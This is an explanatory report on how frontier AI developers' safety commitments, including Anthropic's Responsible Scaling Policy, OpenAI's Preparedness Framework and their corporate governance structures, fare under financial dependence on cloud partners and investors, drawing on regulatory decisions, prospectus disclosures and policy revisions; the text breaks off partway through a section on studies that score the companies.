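# Whether AI developers' safety commitments survive deals with cloud providers and investors

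## What developers promise and why they need larger partners

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the best-known independent ones, while Google builds its Gemini models inside a much larger business. These companies have published safety commitments, which state what they will or will not do to limit harm from their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also adopted unusual legal structures whose stated aim is to keep investors' interests from overriding a public purpose. Both rely on larger companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for computing power and much of their money, so it matters how well they keep their commitments when they need something from those companies.

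*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later adjustments to the model. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, far above that threshold.

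### Why the money runs out

Developers' largest expense is compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes as the specialised chips, data centres and power behind an AI model. They use compute for training, in which thousands of chips run calculations in parallel to build the model, and for serving, or inference, in which chips run the finished model each time a customer sends a request. Customers pay for serving, but training brings in no revenue until the model goes on sale, and by then the developer is usually at work on the next one.

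Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before listing on the stock market. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude. In earlier years, revenue fell far short of costs, and Anthropic needed outside money to cover the difference. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $386 million in 2024 against an operating loss of $2.98 billion, and in 2025 the loss was $8.06 billion.

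By the spring of 2026 the gap had closed, at least for a while, and Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the April to June quarter. It had not outgrown its backers, though, because a developer has to order capacity a year or more before it needs it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while much of the compute bill falls due regardless. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the company's total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion. The share sale in November, the biggest in history, raised about an eighth of that. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) counts more than $107 billion, including planned private sales of stock to Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, so even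 the public offering relied partly on the same partners.

Money alone would not be enough, because the chips are scarce and some of their makers do not sell them. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, found in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the AI chips Amazon, Google and Microsoft design were not for sale, and that developers could use them only through the designer's own cloud service. This restriction has loosened a little since, as Anthropic now also leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom. But Anthropic still tells investors that moving its work to other providers would be costly and slow.

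### The roles a partner can combine

A cloud company in one of these partnerships may hold several roles at the same time, as Amazon does with Anthropic. As an investor, Amazon has put at least $13 billion into the company since 2023. As a compute provider, it rents Anthropic the data centres and chips used to train and run Claude. It is also a reseller. Amazon's cloud customers can buy access to Claude through their existing accounts, and Amazon bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. A partner can also be a customer, when it builds the developer's model into its own products, and a competitor, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models.

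Anthropic describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" in its prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public), quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales through these three companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

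The combination matters for safety commitments because a partner with several roles has influence that does not depend on a vote. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no voting rights, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* adds that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer on the board. Even so, Anthropic would find it hard to ignore a company that supplies its chips, sells its product and lends it money. The dependence runs both ways. Amazon has built a data-centre campus dedicated to Anthropic's models and would not want it to stand idle, and Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers, so it could move work away from Amazon, though not quickly. Shareholdings are therefore a poor guide to who could undermine a safety commitment, though none of this is evidence that Amazon has ever used its position to do so.

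### Six kinds of promise

Developers make their promises in legal forms that differ a great deal in strength, though the wording can sound much the same.

The most familiar kind of promise is the published policy, especially the safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a developer will adopt if a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily. California now requires large developers to have one and lists what it must address, including how the company decides that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines catastrophe fairly narrowly, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have done so by helping to make a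 weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

A promise can also be a clause in a partnership contract. For years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained terms that would change Microsoft's rights if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work.

A developer's promises can also appear in its certificate of incorporation, the founding legal document of a US company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated purpose. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), gives that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that this corporate form allows directors to weigh the public interest but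 does not make them answerable to the public.

A company may supply some of that missing accountability by giving power over its board to a body that investors do not choose. This body is a nonprofit at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its directors. A developer may also make commitments to public officials, as OpenAI did to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Finally, a legislature may impose duties without the developer's consent.

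| Kind of promise | Who can change it | By what decision | Whom they must tell | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The developer | Its own internal approval | In California, the public, with reasons and within 30 days, if a large developer makes a material change | California's Attorney General, against large developers; elsewhere it depends on local law |
| Clause in a partnership contract | The companies that signed it | A joint amendment | Nobody outside, unless securities law requires disclosure | The companies that signed it |
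| Purpose in the certificate of incorporation | The board and the stockholders | A board resolution and a stockholder vote | The stockholders, and the state of incorporation through a filing | Stockholders |
| Control by a nonprofit or trust | Whoever the founding documents name; at Anthropic, the trustees with the board or stockholders, or stockholders alone | Agreement, or a supermajority (a required vote well above half) if the trustees object | The nonprofit or trustees | The nonprofit or trustees, by electing and removing directors |
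| Undertaking to a public official | The company and the official | A revised agreement | The official | The official |
| Duty in law | The legislature | A new statute; a federal one can displace a state one | The public, through the legislative record | The officials whom the law names |

California's law combines features of the first and last rows. The developer writes its own framework and may rewrite it, but it must comply with whatever version is in force, and only the state's Attorney General can sue if it does not. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, so an agency could, in principle, override part of the law through the terms it negotiates as a customer.

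### Durability

A promise is durable if it is hard to change, if any change is visible, and if those who gain from the change also lose something by it. A promise may meet one of these conditions and fail the others badly.

Anthropic's trust is an attempt at the first. Stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent, but only by a supermajority, and the company designed that threshold to rise as the trust gained more board seats. How hard the threshold is to reach depends on who holds the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, changing the trust's powers would be hard for an outside investor but much easier for the people who run the company.

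Under California's rule, a developer can weaken its safety framework without anyone's permission, but it must publicly explain the change within 30 days.

The law looks weakest in its penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eleven minutes at its sales pace in the second quarter of 2026. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would presumably hurt it more than the fine, through lost customers or staff, but that is a guess, and the statute doesn't guarantee it.

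A promise can last and still be a bad one, and early promises about a technology that changes this fast will often be mistaken. Anthropic gave this as its reason for leaving a way around its trustees, calling the trust an experiment and saying that such things rarely come out right the first time. That is a fair point, but it makes the record harder to judge, because a company may make exactly the same amendment to correct a mistake or to escape a burden. The reasons it gives and who benefits are often the only evidence of its motive.

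### Three ways to fail

The most obvious way a commitment can fail is that the parties rewrite it. In April 2026 OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The two companies agreed to the change between themselves, and no outsider had a right to object. The public learned of it only because the companies chose to publish a summary.

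A company can also stop applying a promise without changing its published text, so an outsider comparing versions would not notice. For example, if a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the company could run a weaker test for that ability, or run the right test only after release. California treats failing to follow a framework as a separate offence from failing to publish one. It forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the state may learn of a lapse that the public never hears about.

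A company that made a promise may also cease to be independent. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and the laboratory now builds Google's main models. Large firms have since made deals, described by the FTC, in which they hire a start-up's experts, license its technology and pay a fee without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. The start-up keeps its name, its charter and any policy it has published, but the people who would have carried out the policy now work for the larger firm. FTC staff noted that the big cloud partnerships also leave open the possibility that the cloud company will buy the developer outright.

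### Companies without voters

The public has no vote in any of these decisions. That is true of nearly every company, and it does not worry most people, since customers can shop elsewhere and workers can quit or ask for more. Anthropic argued in 2023 that these options protect the public less as a company's effects on outsiders grow. Someone who never buys an AI model may still be harmed by a cyberattack that one makes possible, and that person has no contract to renegotiate. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic was defending its own unusual structure, but its premise holds whatever one thinks of that structure.

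Buying Anthropic stock gives an investor little say over the company. Since November 2026, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares with one vote each, but the seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board.

The policy researcher Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governing requires setting rules, enforcing them, settling disputes, and holding anyone who disobeys accountable. Developers have set a good deal of the rules for themselves, but the public has to go through officials for the rest. The last two rows of the table are therefore the only ones where the enforcer normally answers to voters, and in each case those voters come from a single state. Californians elect the Attorney General who can sue under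 SB 53, and voters in Delaware, which has about a million people, elect the one who holds OpenAI to its undertakings there.

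## What cloud providers and investors get in return

The companies that finance frontier developers often have no vote, and their influence comes mostly from contracts. Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no voting rights. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2025 but had no right to appoint a director, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority.

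The fullest public account of those contracts comes from FTC staff, who studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency ordered the companies to hand over documents in January 2024. It blacked out many passages to protect trade secrets, and the documents stop at September 2024, before the largest contracts existed.

### What the contracts contain

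Equity gives the partner a share of the gains if the developer's value rises. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, all three partnerships also included revenue sharing, which extended to sales the developers made directly to their own customers. Neither term gives the partner a say in the developer's decisions, but under both it earns more when the developer sells more, and sooner.

The developers also agreed to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud, a practice FTC staff call circular spending. According to public reports, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its developer ran out of money. The investor therefore risks less than the announced sum, and the developer gets something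 closer to prepaid computing than to cash it can spend freely.

Partners also gain access to managers and information. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Some cloud companies saw the developer's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and at least one agreement let the two sides place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" for the infrastructure AI would need.

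Of the rights that partners get, parity clauses may affect safety most directly, though FTC staff treat them as a competition matter. Under such a clause, the developer must offer its models on the partner's cloud on equal terms with its own service. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. A cautious developer might want to release a risky model on its own service first, so that it could watch how people used it and withdraw it quickly if something went wrong. The clause could prevent this, though FTC staff give no example of it doing so.

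Cloud providers can also get exclusive rights. For years OpenAI could run its models only on Microsoft's cloud, until Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on most new capacity instead in January 2025. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was also exclusive, with an exception for artificial general intelligence, while Amazon's licence to use Claude in its own services was non-exclusive.

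Since the FTC study, partners have made more of their investment conditional on later events. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an April 2026 agreement in which Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at once and promised up to $20 billion more tied to milestones. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion coming first and the other $35 billion depending on "certain conditions". OpenAI committed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

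How much such conditions matter for safety depends on what they measure. Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That condition depends on Amazon's performance, so it gives nobody at Anthropic a reason to rush a model.

Anthropic has accepted at least one condition tied to its sales. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises reporting by Fortune, describes a March 2026 deal under which Anthropic may pay part of its Broadcom lease bill with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. The notes carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert at 85% of the market price, so that $85 of debt buys $100 of stock.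 On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

### The "material influence" test

The CMA can review deals that fall well short of a takeover. British law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, normally a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where one company can determine another's policy (its strategic direction and commercial aims) without a majority. The lowest is material influence, where a company can significantly affect another's policy but cannot dictate it. The CMA looks at votes, board seats and whether the target depends on the other company for supplies or finance.

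In 2024 the CMA could review a deal that gave one company influence over another only if the target also had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. The CMA must normally act within four months of a deal being completed or becoming public.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the deadline for reviewing how it gained that influence had long passed by the time the CMA investigated. The CMA therefore examined whether the influence had since grown into control. It took up this question in December 2023, after OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within days to take him back. In between, Microsoft had hired Altman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one.

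The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. However, it called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of events, because most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign and Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later in the inquiry described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, which the published decision does not name.

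The CMA found that Microsoft could use computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that Microsoft had used its position to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives. But OpenAI had found new investors and suppliers during the inquiry. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Because the level of control had not changed, the CMA had no power to intervene.

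In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The deal didn't qualify for merger review because Anthropic's UK turnover was too small and the two companies' combined share of supply was below a quarter. The authority did say that Amazon's right to be consulted on significant business issues could in principle contribute to a finding of material influence.

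Two months later, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no board seat, and other investors held the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic also bought computing power from more than one company. The internal documents that officials reviewed showed mostly technical contact between the companies and no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests on commercial policy.

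Of the three closed cases, only the Google decision contains anything like a finding of independence. All three cover relationships that were much smaller than they are today. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17.0 billion, so low turnover is very unlikely to keep a new deal outside the CMA's jurisdiction. The CMA's test also concerns commercial policy, and a partner could fall short of it while still affecting how long a developer spends on safety testing. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. The decision records this as OpenAI's position, and the CMA made no separate finding on it.

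### What Anthropic owes in late 2026

Anthropic's contracts have since grown to $900.9 billion as of 10 November, up from $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Payments run to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Spread evenly, that would be $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than everything Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

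A spending commitment puts pressure on a company only if the company can't get out of it. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported in September, from a confidential draft of the prospectus, that about 80% of the spending Anthropic then planned either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives a later and higher figure for Google, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives one for SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic.

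| Supplier | Amount | Until | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | $121.3 billion | 2033 | No; it pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | 2036 | No; similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Broadcom equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Not given in the reporting | Only in case of default |
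| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |

The rows do not add up to $900.9 billion because the amounts come from filings of different dates and the total also covers other suppliers. The SpaceX exit terms come from the September draft, when the agreements were worth up to $84.5 billion. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, and told investors that this cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

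Several suppliers also became larger shareholders. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it sold $26.0 billion of non-voting stock privately, at the same $83 a share the public paid. Anthropic (2026) names the buyers as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory-chip maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of it. Amazon was not among the buyers. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so some of the money will probably return to them as payment for what Anthropic has ordered.

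### How a fixed bill bears on a safety decision

If a developer's tests turn up something worrying a week before a release, holding the model back would mean losing sales while payments to Google, Amazon and other partners continued unchanged. The developer's managers can work out the cost of waiting without any partner intervening, and the larger the fixed payments, the worse a delay looks to them.

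Rijo reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If, for example, a delayed release had cut revenue by 10% and costs had stayed the same, revenue would have been $15.3 billion and the operating loss about $2.3 billion, four times the actual loss.

The 10% is invented, and some costs would fall. Resellers would take a smaller cut, and fewer chips would be in use answering customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If all of those costs fell in step with sales, the loss would be closer to $1.7 billion. The actual quarter also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, and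 the delay would have turned it into a loss of $0.3 billion if costs stayed fixed.

In all of these versions the company survives easily. The pressure comes from the consequences of a bad quarter, such as disappointed shareholders or, if sales fell far enough, the more expensive Broadcom notes.

Anthropic may face a decision of this kind before long. The amended prospectus warned that the company might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety framework for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. By November the company had signed contracts for computing power until 2045, and it would still owe most of the payments if it slowed down.

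### Why any one partner's hold may be weak

Anthropic's software can divide work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and the company has begun leasing data-centre capacity without going through a cloud company. A supplier that demanded a hasty release would risk losing future orders to a rival. This argument made up much of the CMA's reasoning about Google in 2024, and OpenAI's search for other suppliers counted against a finding that Microsoft controlled it.

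A delay costing $1.7 billion is also minor compared with the money Anthropic has available. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, according to UA.News, and the listing and private sale then brought in about $117 billion before fees.

Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had available. Chips freed by a delayed release could therefore serve existing models instead, so the lost revenue might be well under 10%.

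The suppliers could also lose money if Anthropic can't pay its bills. If it failed to pay for equipment under one $63 billion financing deal, Broadcom could have to cover as much as $43 billion. A creditor in that position can't easily threaten to put its customer out of business.

These are good reasons to doubt that Amazon or Google could dictate a safety decision. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the total bill puts pressure on Anthropic, because dividing $900.9 billion among more suppliers does not make it smaller. Having a choice of suppliers also does not release Anthropic from contracts it has already signed. That choice is limited too. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to provide all the capacity Anthropic needs.

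### What would show that a partner had changed a safety decision

The best evidence of a partner's influence would be a message asking for an earlier release or lighter testing, followed by the developer's agreement. A contract that tied a payment to a model's release date would also be strong evidence, even if nobody mentioned it in a meeting. Timing is weaker evidence, because a developer that loosened its safety framework shortly before a payment fell due might have done so for the money or because it had learned that the old rule was mistaken. Testimony from staff who worked on the decision could help show which.

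The CMA used documents of this sort to trace commercial influence. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The published decision omits much of the correspondence, so readers cannot tell how far Microsoft's view determined the outcome.

Neither the CMA nor the FTC staff reported a case in which a partner had changed a safety test, a safeguard or a release date on safety grounds. But both were investigating competition and might not have considered a request to shorten a safety test relevant. Their documents also predate the 2026 contracts. The closest case in either record is Altman's return, in which Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, helped defeat a board whose job was to protect the company's purpose. That dispute was about who should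 run OpenAI, and the CMA found that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft.

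## Safety policies that a company can rewrite itself

A developer with a large compute bill can loosen its safety framework without pressure from a partner, because it wrote the framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the largest removed the policy's best-known promise, to stop training stronger models whenever the safeguards for them were not ready.

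### Who approves a change

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. The same two people decide whether a model's risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead, and the officer interprets unclear passages. The people whom the policy restrains therefore draft and interpret it, and only the board can reject an amendment.

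Anthropic's public list of safety policy versions links to a marked-up comparison for most of the minor revisions but not for version 3.0, whose changelog entry consists of two sentences and a link to a blog post. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy might have been unreadable anyway.

Anthropic has no formal waiver procedure, but its current policy allows something close to one. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing its safeguards, and it promises either to keep to that description or to report noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. Staff can therefore change a safeguard and publicly disclose the change months later. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rivals' models already pose, the board and the trustees must both approve the report.

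Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adopted in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, models that approach a dangerous threshold go to councils inside Google. Nobody outside either company votes on changes to its framework, though California's disclosure rule applies to material changes.

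Companies often amend a rule soon after it has inconvenienced them. In October 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of tests for dangerous capabilities three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said that a short deadline produced rushed tests, which is plausible. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, roughly those with standing access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That standard first came into force the same month. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result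 from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft of the model.

An amendment can also strengthen a safety policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trustees the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

### The promise to pause

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and attached stricter safeguards to each higher level. Anthropic (2023) committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. The tests were meant to trigger with a sixfold margin before the danger point, so that a model could not become dangerous between two rounds of testing.

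If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the warning proved false, it would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put measures in place to protect the weights. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights at once and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic summed this up in the document as a commitment to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply".

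Two other provisions made the promise more credible. Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

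Later versions kept the word "pause" for a while but narrowed the commitment attached to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to use interim safeguards of equal strength in place of the full set. A footnote also let it lower its requirements if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

| Version | If the safeguards are not ready | If a rival is less careful |
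|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release until they are | No change, except in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use interim measures of equal strength; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of any model at least as capable until security is adequate | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to act |
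| 3.4, July 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every relevant rival has strong protections and Anthropic has fallen short of them | No duty to delay |

The two remaining duties to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic's amended prospectus warned the company might "imminently" reach. A model's ability to help make a biological weapon would not trigger either duty. The first applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which would be hard to find while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength. The second does not apply if even one competitor is careless.

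Version 3 also dropped a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the 2025 text, if a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and the new Risk Reports cover much of the same ground for all its public models. But Anthropic no longer has to argue that the risk is acceptable, and can report that a risk is high and proceed.

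### The reasons and the reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and were out of date by the time they finished. Second, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to call for, including a standard of security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible".

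Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that he did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

A further argument was that if declaring a model dangerous forces a company to stop, the company has a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, found this persuasive after a "rather negative" first reaction. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do safety research, or kept the promise and used the 2025 footnote to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to play down its own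 contribution to the danger. They thought dropping the promise openly was better than either. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and they had doubted that it would ever pause.

They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause by releasing a model risks scandal and perhaps action by regulators. It gets much less attention if it publishes a report admitting high risk and releases the model anyway.

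People close to the matter disagree about what Anthropic had promised, and so about whether it broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had expected such a new kind of policy to change beyond recognition, and he had written before about escape clauses for companies whose rivals did not follow suit. He conceded that it had been easy to mistake the policy for a binding unilateral promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. In the online discussion of the piece, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. He argued that nobody has committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another participant replied that the old text had been perfectly clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the policy could be amended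 was a separate matter.

The early documents support the critics. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government in 2023 that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the pause was perhaps its most notable aspect. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic warned readers to expect amendments but described most of them as incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It later followed its published amendment procedure to remove a commitment it had encouraged people to rely on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now put no value on any developer's safety commitments. That seems too strong, since Anthropic did build and switch on the ASL-3 safeguards when it could not rule out that a model needed them.

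### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its framework openly and in advance. The first version, from December 2023, let the company release only models it rated medium risk or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version replaced this rule with two capability levels, High and Critical, that require safeguards. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that a dangerous model already in circulation raises the risk for everyone, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm.

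OpenAI's conditions require it to confirm that the rival's release has changed the situation, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 footnote did not require the company to stay more protective than its rival, though it did oblige the company to lobby for regulation.

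However, this floor can drop when competitors use weaker safeguards. If OpenAI requires five safeguards and a serious competitor releases a comparable model with two, OpenAI could drop to three and still be the more careful company. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, and the least careful company at the frontier would in effect set the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind also wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. By the spring of 2025, all three developers had therefore reserved some room to do less if others did less.

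In its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition, and it competes for customers, chips and researchers with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded.

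OpenAI could always easily avoid acting on its promise to assist a value-aligned competitor. It alone judges which projects count as value-aligned and how close they are to building AGI, and it left the details of any assistance to case-by-case agreements. Its funding from Microsoft may also have made the promise harder to carry out. While Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, OpenAI would probably have needed Microsoft's consent to give that technology to a competitor. This was never tested, because OpenAI never tried to do so.

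### Scoring the companies

Two studies from 2025 tried to measure how well companies across the industry keep these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards, on topics such as outside testing, protection of model weights and public reporting. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 signatories, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024.

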